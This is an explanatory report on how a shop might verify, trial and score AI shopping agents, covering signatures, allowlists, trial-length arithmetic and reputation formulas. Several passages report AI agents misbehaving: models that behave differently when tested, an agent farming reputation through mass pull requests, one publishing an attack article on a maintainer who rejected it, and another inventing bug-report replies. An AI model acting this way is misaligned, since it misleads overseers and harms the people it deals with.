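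A signature that covers only the shop's domain name is also fairly weak. Anyone who sees it, such as an intermediary that handles the request, can attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The signature doesn't cover the contents of the request unless the agent adds a fingerprint of them. If the assistant signed an order for one coffee machine and someone changed it to four, the signature would still be valid. That hardly matters for browsing, but at checkout the shop would do well to require a signature that covers the page, the order and a number that the agent never reuses.

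### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the request came from somebody holding a key published at a particular URL. Meunier and Major state explicitly that it doesn't tell the shop who operates the agent. It also doesn't establish whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. When the key is in the reserved location, the shop also learns that whoever controls the domain endorses the key. But a fraudster can register a domain, publish a key there and pass every check. He can then abandon the domain and start again with another, which the protocol doesn't try to prevent.

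The shop doesn't learn who the customer is either, because the draft forbids tying a signing key to an individual. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026), a signature also doesn't show that a language model is involved, because a simple script can use the same credentials.

The operator can replace its key without changing the URL, so the shop can recognise an agent it has dealt with before and attach a record to the URL. If a thief steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its site. The thief's requests will continue to pass at each shop until that shop refreshes its stored copy.

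Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn against treating a missing signature as a sign that the sender is automated, human or evading detection.

### Verified and signed agents at Cloudflare

Somebody therefore has to investigate the company behind the URL. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, does this for its customers. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, an agent must identify itself reliably to get on the list, using Web Bot Auth, published IP addresses with a stable User-Agent, or reverse DNS. It must also follow a site's published instructions for bots and keep to a reasonable rate of requests, and Cloudflare must not have observed it evading site owners' preferences or attacking sites. Operators apply through an online form, and Cloudflare removes agents that break the rules.

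Until 1 July 2026, Cloudflare kept a separate category for assistants like the one at the shop. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* (2025) defined a "signed agent" as one that takes direction from end users, runs on a platform that signs its requests, and complies with Cloudflare's policy. Cloudflare has since merged this category into its verified list, where it labels each entry "direct" if only one operator can send requests under that name, or "intermediary" if many different users can.

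The shopping assistant would be an intermediary, which raises a problem that Cloudflare calls *transitive trust*. The shop may trust the assistant's operator without trusting everyone who uses the assistant. A thief with a customer's password can open an account with a reputable assistant and use it to shop, and the request will arrive with a valid signature from a verified agent. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user, so that a site can apply its rules to the person as well.

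The new scheme also classifies agents by what they do. "Agent" covers visiting a page for a person, and "Transact" covers checking out for them. This is close to the separation between browsing and payment that a shop needs. However, a site owner can switch on a ready-made rule for "Agent" but not for "Transact", so the shop would have to write its own rule for its checkout pages.

Before the merger, Agent Community, which runs its own verification scheme, objected that Cloudflare's list is centralised and that operators need a minimum volume of traffic to get on it. If that minimum still applies, a shop that admits only listed agents shuts out new assistants, much as it would by requiring a minimum reputation score.

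### Certificates and the TRUSTe study

An allowlist is useful only if good agents are more likely than bad ones to be on it. A list can fall short of this even when the company keeping it has respectable rules, as happened with the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested the best-known seal, TRUSTe, and found that sites with it were less trustworthy than sites without it.

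He began with the condition that a seal must meet to raise a rational visitor's confidence:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

It is hard to find out which sites are trustworthy. Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. It entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched these results to TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the web's most popular sites.

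| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It also remained when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, so it can't be explained by TRUSTe's members having more features that could fail a test.

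Edelman attributes the result to *adverse selection*: a seal that is easy to get is most attractive to those who have trouble earning trust in other ways. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' assessments of themselves, and the sites it certified paid its fees. A fact sheet he cites lists only two revocations in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints that TRUSTe received from January 2003 led it to require any change from a member. The membership also seems to have deteriorated. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's standards, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. (Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.)

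When an earlier version of the study circulated, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to change something first. This doesn't really answer Edelman, since the 88% that passed could still be worse than average if the applicants were bad enough to begin with. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for spam and unwanted software, which TRUSTe's privacy rules didn't restrict. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to what visitors cared about, but it doesn't show that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules.

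Stricter checks may help. BBBOnLine, a rival seal, required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample (1.0%) were untrustworthy, but with so few sites the difference isn't statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimated relationship was even negative, though again not significantly. The process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates in total, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

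Cloudflare has some advantages over TRUSTe. It can watch how an agent behaves across many sites, and its customers include the sites that suffer if it lists a bad agent. But adverse selection is still possible, because an operator whose agents keep getting blocked has more reason to apply than one whose agents go unnoticed. A shop considering any list of agents should ask how many applicants the list's owner turns down, who pays for the list, and whether anyone has compared the conduct of listed and unlisted agents.

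### Personal vouching

A small community can rely on its members' judgement instead of a certifier's. By early 2026, open-source software projects had a particular need to do this. They accept code changes from strangers, and the effort of understanding the code well enough to propose one used to deter most people who lacked the skill. With AI tools, anybody can produce a plausible-looking change in minutes, and a volunteer then has to read it. In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released a system meant to deal with the large number of submissions (Willison, 2026).

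Hashimoto publishes the system, *Vouch*, under his GitHub name, mitchellh. Each project keeps a text file of usernames, with a minus sign before those it has denounced. When a newcomer proposes a change, an automated check looks for their name in the file. If nobody has vouched for them, the system can close the proposal before anyone reads it. A collaborator with the right to edit the code can vouch for the newcomer with a one-word comment, or denounce them and optionally give a reason. Each project decides whom to vouch for or denounce, and what the consequences are.

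Vouch is an allowlist by default, but changing one setting turns it into a blocklist. A blocklist helps projects that want newcomers, but volunteers still have to read whatever strangers send.

Projects can also read each other's files and automatically trust anyone another project trusts. Good contributors then don't have to earn trust from scratch in each project, but one careless vouch may also admit someone to several other projects that have no first-hand knowledge of them.

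Vouch checks the account that submits the work, not the agent that produced it. An agent working through a person's account is therefore admitted on that person's reputation, which gives the person a reason to read its output first. Vouch exempts collaborators who can already edit the code and accounts that GitHub recognises as bots, so a project that wanted to screen openly declared agents would need another rule.

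Hashimoto calls the system experimental. His own project, Ghostty, uses it, but the documentation contains no figures on how much bad work it stops or how many good contributors it puts off. Vouching also depends on people knowing each other, or at least being able to look at each other's work. Nobody at the shop knows the assistant's operator, and a thousand new assistants would be too many to vouch for by hand. The shop could borrow another retailer's list, but it would then depend on how carefully that retailer had checked.

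### Agents that don't identify themselves

Signatures and lists help only with agents that declare themselves, and few personal assistants seem to. Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* cites an Arkose Labs figure that personal AI agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time. Arkose sells software for detecting agents that don't, and the article doesn't explain how the company arrived at the number. DataDome, another vendor, claimed in the headline of a 2026 report that 80% of agents fail to identify themselves properly. The two figures probably cover different kinds of agent, and neither is a sound basis for estimating the share of agents that identify themselves at a particular shop.

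A narrower independent study, *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), supports this. It examined seven agents that operate a web browser and names four that don't take part in Web Bot Auth: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. This counts products and doesn't measure their share of traffic. *FP-Agent* also tested whether all seven could complete tasks on a purpose-built website with both of the controls against AI bots in Cloudflare's free plan turned on. Six succeeded. The only one fully blocked was Manus, which was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself. The test predates Cloudflare's changes of July 2026, but it exposed a bad incentive, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block than one that doesn't.

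The same agent can send both signed and unsigned requests. Maynard reports that OpenAI's Dots signs its requests when it runs in OpenAI's cloud but not when it uses the customer's own computer. OpenAI advises customers to try their own computer if a website blocks the cloud version. So if the shop refuses the signed version, the same customer's agent may return a minute later from her home IP address, looking like an ordinary browser, and the shop will have lost the signature without keeping the agent out.

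A site can use a visitor's behaviour to spot silent agents. Wang and colleagues found that the agents they tested jumped straight to whatever they clicked on, while humans moved the mouse across the page, and that agents typed with much more regular timing. A classifier using this behaviour and the browser's technical characteristics distinguished all seven agents from each other and from 56 students. It was less reliable on unfamiliar tasks when it used behaviour alone, and Wang and colleagues expect agents to become more humanlike. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, report 100% accuracy in identifying six agents on their own test site. But a shop may have to decide after only three requests, when their classifier had an F1 score of just over 60%.

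When agents are a small share of visitors, even a good detector can flag more people than agents. Xu and Li told people, agents and simple bots apart with an average accuracy of 95.8%, using visits from twelve people and nine automated set-ups. Suppose a shop had a detector with an error rate of 4.2% for people and agents alike, and that 100 of its 10,000 visitors were agents. The detector would correctly flag about 96 agents and wrongly flag about 416 people. If the shop blocked everyone flagged, more than four in five of the visitors it blocked would be people.

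Xu and Li also propose testing whether a visitor uses a language model. The site fills a story template with random facts and asks a question about the story that should be hard to answer with a simple script. Eight language models answered 96.5% of such questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The test could protect a site from simple scripts that flood it with junk. It wouldn't protect the shop from a thief who runs a real agent, and it would turn away a few honest agents.

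A shop that refuses an honest agent may lose a sale without knowing it. Maynard reports complaints from shoppers whose agents couldn't finish a purchase, usually because a general defence against bots had blocked them, rather than a decision about that agent. He expects these customers to go to a site that works, not to look for an agent with better credentials. The shop's records would probably show a blocked bot but not the lost sale.

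The shop can at least avoid making a refusal final. Under Web Bot Auth, a site can answer an unsigned request by asking for a signature, so an agent that can sign gets a second chance. An agent running on the customer's own computer could still be allowed to browse, with the shop asking the customer herself to approve the order.

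## Setting the length and limits of a trial period

If the shop lets an unknown assistant place orders under restrictions during a trial, it can learn how the assistant behaves before much depends on it. The trial can also discourage an operator from cheating and returning under a new name, because it would have to go through the restrictions again.

These purposes call for different trials. To learn about the assistant, the shop needs to give it roughly the work it will do later, and an honest operator need not lose anything. To put new names at a disadvantage, the shop has to make restricted access worth clearly less than full access, which works even if nobody looks at the results. A shop that sets a thirty-day trial without deciding what it is for may achieve little of either.

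### Limits during the trial

The simplest limits are on the number of actions and on spending. If the assistant may place twenty orders of up to €50 each, it can cost the shop about €1,000, plus fees. But that limit applies to one identity, and somebody with a hundred accounts could cost the shop €100,000. The shop therefore also needs a combined cap on all newcomers, although an honest newcomer that arrives during an attack will have to wait.

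Human approval protects individual orders, but it can hide the assistant's mistakes from the shop. If a customer corrects an order from four coffee machines to one, the sale goes through, and a shop that counts complaints will record a success. The shop should also record what the assistant originally proposed. Approval becomes less reliable as the number of orders grows. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, warn that a highly capable system might manipulate the people checking it, or produce more decisions than they can check. Even with an ordinary assistant, a customer who has approved nineteen correct orders may not read the twentieth carefully.

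The shop can also restrict a newcomer to actions that the shop can undo. For example, it can cancel an order it hasn't dispatched, so holding a newcomer's orders for a day keeps them reversible during that day. But it can't take back an address that an agent has read.

These limits all make the trial less like the period after it. A trial capped at €50 shows whether the assistant can read a request, but a thief waiting for a €4,000 order has no reason to reveal himself by stealing €50.

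The shop then has to decide what ends the trial. Promoting an assistant after a fixed time is easy to administer, but one that placed no orders for thirty days would pass. Requiring a certain number of orders guarantees some evidence, but an operator could place twenty easy orders in an afternoon from its own accounts. A test lets the shop choose difficult cases, such as a product page with planted instructions, but it finds only the faults somebody thought to test for. Combining them probably makes sense, for instance by requiring twenty orders from different customers over at least two weeks, and a few tests.

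### How many clean actions are enough

Suppose each of the assistant's actions has the same chance *p* of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of *n* actions without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Actions without harm | Harm rates above this are ruled out |
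|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that harms somebody once in every 20 actions, on average, could still complete 50 actions without harming anyone. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 actions without harm.

The bound means that an agent with a harm rate of 5.8% has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a fifty-action trial, not that an agent that passes is 95% likely to be safe. An operator who enters such an agent under twenty names can expect one of them to pass.

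The more the shop stands to lose on a bad order, the more evidence it needs. In the earlier example, it made €60 on an honest order for a coffee machine and lost €360 on a bad one, so it broke even at one bad order in seven. Twenty clean orders are just enough to rule out a worse rate. With a gain of *g* and a loss of *L*, the shop needs about 3(*g* + *L*)/*g* clean orders. If a bad order cost €5,940 instead, it would need about 300. The assistant could therefore finish its trial for coffee machines long before its trial for, say, bulk orders on credit, and the shop has no reason to combine the two.

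A long trial that ends at the first failure can also reject an assistant that is safe enough. Suppose the shop will tolerate 1 harmful action in 1,000, and an assistant causes only 1 in 2,000. It still has a 78% chance of causing at least one harm in a trial of 3,000 actions. The shop could allow one failure and demand a longer run, since the bound on the harm rate after one harmful action in *n* is about 4.7/*n*. Or it could consider what went wrong, since a late delivery shouldn't count the same as a stolen card.

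The calculation also assumes that the actions are independent and representative, and they often won't be. Fifty orders may come in five batches of ten, each following a single set of instructions, so all ten orders in a batch go right or wrong together. The shop then has only five observations, and the bound is 45%. Even fifty independent orders for single coffee machines are weak evidence of what the assistant will do when a page advertises a discount for buying in bulk.

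### What a new name should cost

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, ask whether a community has to treat newcomers badly. In their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each player cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell a renamed cheater from a real newcomer. At the end of each period, a share α of the players leaves and new players replace them.

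If names were permanent, players could sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who had cheated in the previous period. When players can change names freely, a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. In theory, the whole population could threaten to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheats, but then one player who cheats by mistake would end cooperation for everybody, and in a large population somebody makes that mistake nearly every period.

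What does survive mistakes is a convention that Friedman and Resnick call *paying your dues*. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time. A newcomer who puts up with this becomes established, while a cheat who changes names has to go through it again. The average payoff per period is then close to

1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 if everybody always cooperated. If a tenth of the players leave each period, that is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and mistakes are rare but do happen, no equilibrium does significantly better. (The proof requires that fewer than 30% of players leave each period.)

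Hu and colleagues cite this result as showing that costly identity is formally necessary for reputation. The paper's conclusion is weaker. In the dues-paying equilibrium, names are free, but a great deal of cooperation survives because the dues make it costly to start over under a new name. The model also leaves out a trial's other purpose, learning about newcomers, because its ordinary players are all alike. A shop whose newcomers differ can use the same trial to learn about them.

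Friedman and Resnick consider slow starts, where newcomers play for low stakes until they have a reputation, less efficient than dues. A veteran who cheats a newcomer gains part of what the newcomer loses, whereas the sales lost when the shop caps a newcomer's orders at €50 benefit nobody. On this reasoning, if the shop only wanted to make new names costly, it would do better to give newcomers full access and charge them a higher commission. But the cap also limits losses while the shop is still learning about them.

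The same logic gives a way to set the length. Suppose full access is worth 10 to an operator in each period and trial access is worth 2. The operator values income in the next period at 0.95 of income now. Once promoted, it can cheat for a one-off gain of 60, after which it loses its name and starts a new trial in the next period. With *F* for full access, *R* for restricted access, δ for the discount factor and *T* for the length of the trial, a gain *C* from cheating isn't worthwhile if

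*C* < δ(*F* − *R*)(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ)

For a trial of nine periods the right-hand side is 56, which is too little to deter. For ten it is 61, so ten periods is the shortest trial that works. But an honest newcomer goes through the same ten periods, starting at once, and this costs it

8 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰)/0.05 ≈ 64

Immediate full access would have been worth 200 to it, so the trial takes nearly a third of that.

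Making the trial harsher doesn't reduce this burden. If trial access were worth nothing, eight periods would be enough, but the honest newcomer would lose 67 over them. In any trial, a returning cheat has to lose more than the 60 he gained, and the shop has to impose the same loss on everyone it can't tell apart from him.

As the trial gets longer, the right-hand side approaches a limit of 152, so even a trial that never ended wouldn't deter an operator that could gain more than that. Excluding the operator completely and permanently would raise the limit only to 190, the value of all its future access. The limit is much lower for an operator that expects to be gone soon. With a discount factor of 0.8, the limit is 32, so no trial would deter the operator from taking the 60.

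The shop can do more by reducing what a promoted agent can steal. If a permanent spending cap cuts the gain from cheating to 30, the trial can be five periods long and costs an honest newcomer 36. Where a cap can't reduce the gain, the shop needs a safeguard other than a longer trial, such as a deposit that the operator forfeits if the agent cheats. These figures are illustrative. The shop would have to estimate its own, and could start with the value of the orders it would dispatch before noticing a fraud.

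Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee. A fee needn't waste anything, but it affects rich and poor differently. In one of their examples, money matters a hundred times less to some players than to others, and a fee that deters the rich players would be more than a poor player could hope to earn. For AI agents, a fee large enough to deter a well-funded fraudster could also keep out a student with a useful assistant.

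Their preferred solution is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for her in a given community. A cryptographic method keeps the intermediary from seeing which pseudonym it has certified. She can't come back under a second one, so other members can trust her from the start. This is similar to the possible change to the Chinese system described earlier, which would give each shop its own reference for a person. It has the same weakness if people lend out their identities. It also removes only the need to discourage people from taking new names, so the shop would still have to find out whether her assistant can read an order.

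### Trials on Wikipedia and in email

The English-language Wikipedia has long used trial periods for automated editors. An operator who wants to run a bot files a public request describing its task. A member of the volunteer Bot Approvals Group can then authorise a trial limited to a set number of edits or days; fifty edits is a common limit. The operator posts a link to the results, and reviewers approve the bot, extend the trial, or reject the request. An approved account normally gets a "bot" flag, which hides its edits from the default list of recent changes, so other editors watch it less closely.

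Fifty clean edits rule out only error rates over 5.8%, by the calculation above. That is more acceptable on Wikipedia than at a shop, because an editor can undo a bad edit in seconds. The reviewers also read the edits, so they can notice faults that nobody would have complained about. Most of these bots are scripts that apply a fixed rule, so fifty edits show more of what they will do than fifty actions by a language model would.

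Approval covers a particular task, so an operator can fix small faults without asking again but usually needs to make a new request for a new task. This is a reasonable model for agents whose software keeps changing, although it relies on operators to report changes honestly. There seem to be no published figures on how trials affect the rate at which bots later malfunction.

Email has a much shorter trial, called *greylisting*. When a message arrives with an unfamiliar combination of internet address, sender and recipient, the receiving server replies with a temporary error. A normal sending server tries again later, and the receiving server then accepts the message. The Internet Engineering Task Force's 2012 guidance, RFC 6647, recommends accepting retries between one minute and 24 hours after the first attempt, and deleting the record of an address after a week without traffic, in case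 the address now belongs to someone else.

Greylisting reveals almost nothing about the sender. It worked because much spam came from programs that sent each message once and never retried, so a delay stopped most spam with little inconvenience to honest senders. Evan Harris, who proposed the method in 2003, reported that it blocked well over 90% of spam in his early tests. He expected spammers to start retrying, but hoped the delay would at least allow time to add them to blocklists. An agent can easily wait and retry, so a waiting period alone is unlikely to separate good agents from bad ones for long.

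Large senders of email also go through a kind of trial, called *warm-up*. Mailbox providers are suspicious of sudden high volumes from an unfamiliar address, so a new sender starts with a few messages to people likely to open them and increases the number over several weeks. Amazon's email service spreads this over about 45 days by default. The gradual increase limits the damage at each step, and complaints can stop the increase early. But companies now sell automated warm-up, in which networks of mailboxes send, open and answer each other's messages to create a good record. An operator could create a good record for its agents in the same way, by having them buy from each other.

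### Promotion by audit

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose markets for AI agents in which reputation determines access. To enter, an agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. It would register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and data it could use, and it would have to renew its safety certificate periodically as tests improved. They worry that safety checks make careful agents slower and more expensive, so that careless ones win the business. To counter this, they propose that certified agents command higher prices. This would also help deter misconduct, because agents with full access would earn more relative to those with restricted access.

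*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) describes a more detailed scheme in which an agent's rights rise in levels, from small pre-approved tasks, through negotiating its own contracts, to creating sub-agents and modifying itself. Each level has a higher budget ceiling. To move up, the agent has to pass three audits designed to make it fail. They test whether it still obeys its instructions when these are compressed, whether it accepts fabricated claims, and how it handles ethical dilemmas under pressure from invented authorities. The lowest result sets the agent's level, so an agent that reaches level 4 on two audits and level 1 on the third gets level 1.

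Certification also weakens over time. Baxi multiplies each score by e^(−λ*t*), where *t* is the time since the last audit and λ sets how fast the score falls. He doesn't choose a value for λ. If it were 0.01 per day and a level required a score of 0.80, an agent that scored 0.90 would drop below it after 12 days, and one that scored 0.95 after 17. The agent also faces random audits between scheduled ones, more often at higher levels. If it fails one, it is demoted at once. A change to the model's weights or architecture voids the certificate.

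An audit avoids some of the problems with counting clean actions. The auditor can ask hard questions without waiting for them to come up in real orders, and an operator can't pass by generating a lot of easy orders. However, the certificate stays valid when the operator changes the agent's prompt or tools. An operator that rents its model from another company can't fingerprint the weights, because it doesn't have them.

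Baxi's formal guarantees are weaker than they look. He proves that an agent's exposure stays below its ceiling, but he defines exposure as the total of the penalties in its contracts. A contract with a €500 penalty therefore adds only €500 to an agent's exposure, even if the agent could do €40,000 of damage under it. He also claims that the economy never becomes less safe as it grows, measuring safety as the average robustness of its agents, weighted by exposure. His proof shows only that a newcomer's contribution isn't negative, but a newcomer with below-average robustness still lowers the average. For example, if the only agent in an economy has a robustness of 0.9 and an exposure of 1,000, adding an agent with a robustness of 0.5 and an exposure of 100 lowers the average to 0.86.

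Nobody has tested the scheme with real agents in a market, and Baxi says it needs simulations or a pilot. The scheme would also need evidence that agents with good audit results cause less harm afterwards.

### What a trial can miss

An operator who knows when a trial ends can wait until then to start cheating. Even if the operator is honest, the agent may behave well only because it notices the trial, since some language models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of a market's monitoring secret from its agents. The shop can also continue random checks after promotion, but occasional checks are slow to find uncommon faults. If a promoted assistant gets one order in a hundred wrong and the shop checks one in twenty, it will take about 2,000 orders on average to find a mistake.

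Some harms are too rare for any practical trial to detect. An action that goes badly wrong once in 10,000 times, at a cost of €1 million, has an expected cost of €100 each time an agent takes it. The shop would need around 30,000 clean actions to rule out that rate. Sixty shops with 500 orders each could reach this total together if they used the same version of the assistant and trusted each other's reports. Otherwise the shop needs a permanent limit on the damage the assistant can do, because no feasible period of good behaviour would justify removing it.

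Updates to the assistant also make a long trial hard to complete. A trial of 3,000 orders takes a month if the assistant places 100 a day. If every update restarted the trial, an operator that updates its model monthly would never finish. As a compromise, the shop could run a shorter repeat trial after a major change, ideally rerunning the tests most likely to expose a difference and restoring the old spending cap for a few days.

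### Records built by automation

Open-source projects also have an informal trial. A newcomer proposes small changes, known as pull requests, and a maintainer reviews them and merges the good ones. After enough merges, the newcomer may gain more influence and eventually the right to edit the code directly. Before AI tools, faking a good record took a lot of work.

In early 2026, an agent calling itself Kai Gritun showed how quickly software can build such a record. According to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, the agent's account on GitHub, the main host for open-source code, was created on 1 February. Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and maintainers had merged several of them, some into widely used projects. The agent then emailed maintainers to offer its services for pay, citing the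 merged changes as proof of its competence.

One recipient was Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for the security company Socket. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent told him it was autonomous. Socket calls the practice *reputation farming* and warns that it could prepare the way for attacks on important software. The warning is about what somebody could do with such a record, and the merged changes themselves may have been perfectly good. Socket also sells protection against such attacks.

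A simple count of pull requests is a poor basis for promotion. The 103 pull requests were spread across 95 repositories, so most projects received only one and could not have learned much from it. Yet the public total looked like the record of a busy contributor. That total might have helped the newcomer at a project that relies on general activity or automatically accepts other projects' trust, but it would not have helped at one that counts only work in its own repository.

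A patient attacker can defeat this kind of trial too. The person or group behind the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression tool used throughout Linux, had contributed to the project for more than two years. Automation lets somebody run many such efforts at once, which also undermines the calculation of what an operator loses by cheating. In that calculation, an operator that cheats has to wait ten periods for its next name to gain full access. But it could start two accounts together, have both promoted after ten periods, then cheat with one and carry on with the other the next day. Trial access is worth 2 a period, so the spare account may even have been worth the effort of running it. Friedman and Resnick's model excludes this because each player has only one name at a time.

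A longer trial only forces an operator who keeps accounts in reserve to plan further ahead. Limiting how many accounts a person or company can have on trial or in reserve would be more effective, but this requires some way to tie each account to its owner. Some agents have operated under invented human identities, so an account that appears to belong to a person isn't enough to establish who owns it.

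Projects can also demand something harder to automate. Matplotlib, a popular charting library, requires a human to take part in any new code contribution and show that they understand the change. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, describes applying this rule to close a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched his past contributions and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The rule kept the code out, but a project's limits apply only within the project. Shambaugh had no operator to complain to because nobody knew who owned the agent.

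Newcomers can also do damage with rights that seem too minor to need a trial. *Rogue AI Agent Wrecked Fedora's Installer* (Kunal, 2026) reports that an unsupervised agent spent weeks reassigning bug reports and inventing replies to them in Fedora, a version of Linux. The agent also got a change merged into Fedora's installer. The source is a second-hand blog post, so its details may be unreliable, but it suggests that projects should limit how many bug reports a new account can alter, as well as what code it can submit.

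The more drastic option is to offer no trial and shut newcomers out. GitHub now lets projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from invited collaborators, according to Hackaday's *What About The Droid Attack On The Repos?* (2026). This saves maintainers from reviewing a flood of automated submissions, but it also turns away the stranger who finds a bug and fixes it. A project could still accept such fixes by allowing each new account one pull request at a time. Someone with a single fix would hardly notice the limit, but to contain an operator with a hundred accounts, the project would also need to cap the total number of newcomers' requests waiting for review.

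## Scoring behaviour and resisting faked scores

Once the assistant has placed some orders, the shop has to turn the results into a score it can act on, and it may want to include reports from other shops. Counting good and bad orders is easy, but reports are hard to trust because anyone who gains from a good score, or from a rival's bad one, has a reason to invent them.

### The Beta formula

A common starting point is the formula that Jøsang and Ismail proposed in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002):

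score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

An agent with 98 good reports and 2 bad ones scores 99/102, or 0.97. An agent with 8 good reports and no bad ones scores 9/10, or 0.90, and an agent with no record scores 0.50. A simple percentage would rank the agent with 8 reports first, at 100%.

The score, (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2), estimates the chance that the next action will be good. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming, before any reports arrive, that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A newcomer therefore starts at 0.5, which is pessimistic for a shop where most newcomers are honest. If the shop knows that 95% of first orders from new assistants turn out well, it can use (good + 19)/(good + bad + 20) instead, so that a newcomer starts at 0.95. But then any agent whose score has fallen below 0.95 could raise it by starting again under a new name.

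A single number also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In the coffee-machine example, the shop broke even at one bad order in seven, a success rate of 0.86. Both agents score above that, but under the formula's assumptions there is a 25% chance that the true success rate of the agent with eight reports is below 0.86. For the agent with a hundred reports, the chance is less than one in 10,000.

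The amount of evidence behind a score matters when a program makes the decision. *ERC-8259*, a draft standard by a developer who posts as ibonon, would let smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) admit agents that score above 700 out of 1,000, restrict those between 300 and 700, and reject the rest, with a separate check for reported threats. In the discussion below the draft, Pablo of Agent Health Monitor, a company that scores agents, objects that a score of 400 based on one observation is different from the same score based on two hundred. He would publish a confidence level beside each score, as Cairn does, so that a program needn't reject an agent with few observations.

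### Old reports and different tasks

The basic formula gives a report from last year as much weight as one from yesterday. Suppose the assistant earned its 98 good reports and 2 bad ones a year ago, and its operator has since switched to a cheaper model. This month it gets five orders right and five wrong. If the shop counts all reports equally, the score is 104/112, or 0.93. If the shop instead multiplies its old totals by 0.9 every month, last year's reports keep only 28% of their weight, and the score is 0.84, just below the break-even point.

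Decay limits the scores of agents that people seldom use. With the same factor, an assistant that places one flawless order every three months never scores above about 0.82. Decay also means that an agent with only bad reports drifts back towards 0.50 while it is inactive.

An overall score can hide a weakness at one kind of task. An assistant with 200 good orders and three botched refunds scores 0.98 overall, but 0.20 on refunds alone. The shop should also score small and large orders separately, just as it gives them separate trials. But each score is then based on fewer reports, and every agent starts as a newcomer at each kind of task. The shop could partly offset this by carrying over some of an agent's record from other tasks, for example by counting ten good purchases as one good refund.

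### Weighting the reporters

The shop knows what happened with its own orders, but when it uses other shops' reports, it also has to decide how much to believe each reporter. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a way for file-sharing networks to give more weight to the opinions of participants whom others trust.

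Each participant first subtracts its bad experiences with every other participant from its good ones, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to these results. Together, the divisions form a matrix *C*. The overall trust scores **t** are the solution to

**t** = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ**t** + *a***p**

The first term passes each participant's trust on to those it has rated well. In every round, the second term returns a share *a* of all trust to the few participants listed in **p**, whom the system's designers chose in advance.

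Suppose the shop is the only participant chosen in advance, *a* is 0.2, and the shop trusts two retailers equally. The first retailer gives all its trust back to the shop. The second gives 90% back and 10% to a new agent. That agent belongs to a fraudster with many fake names that praise only each other. The shop ends up with 51% of the trust, each retailer with 20%, and the fake names with 8% in total, regardless of how many there are.

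The result depends on **p**. If *a* were zero, the fake names would eventually hold all the trust, because trust would flow in from the second retailer every round and never flow out. If **p** gave every name an equal share, creating more names would bring in more trust. Even in the example, the fraudster gains from circular praise, which turns the 1.6% flowing in from the retailer into 8%.

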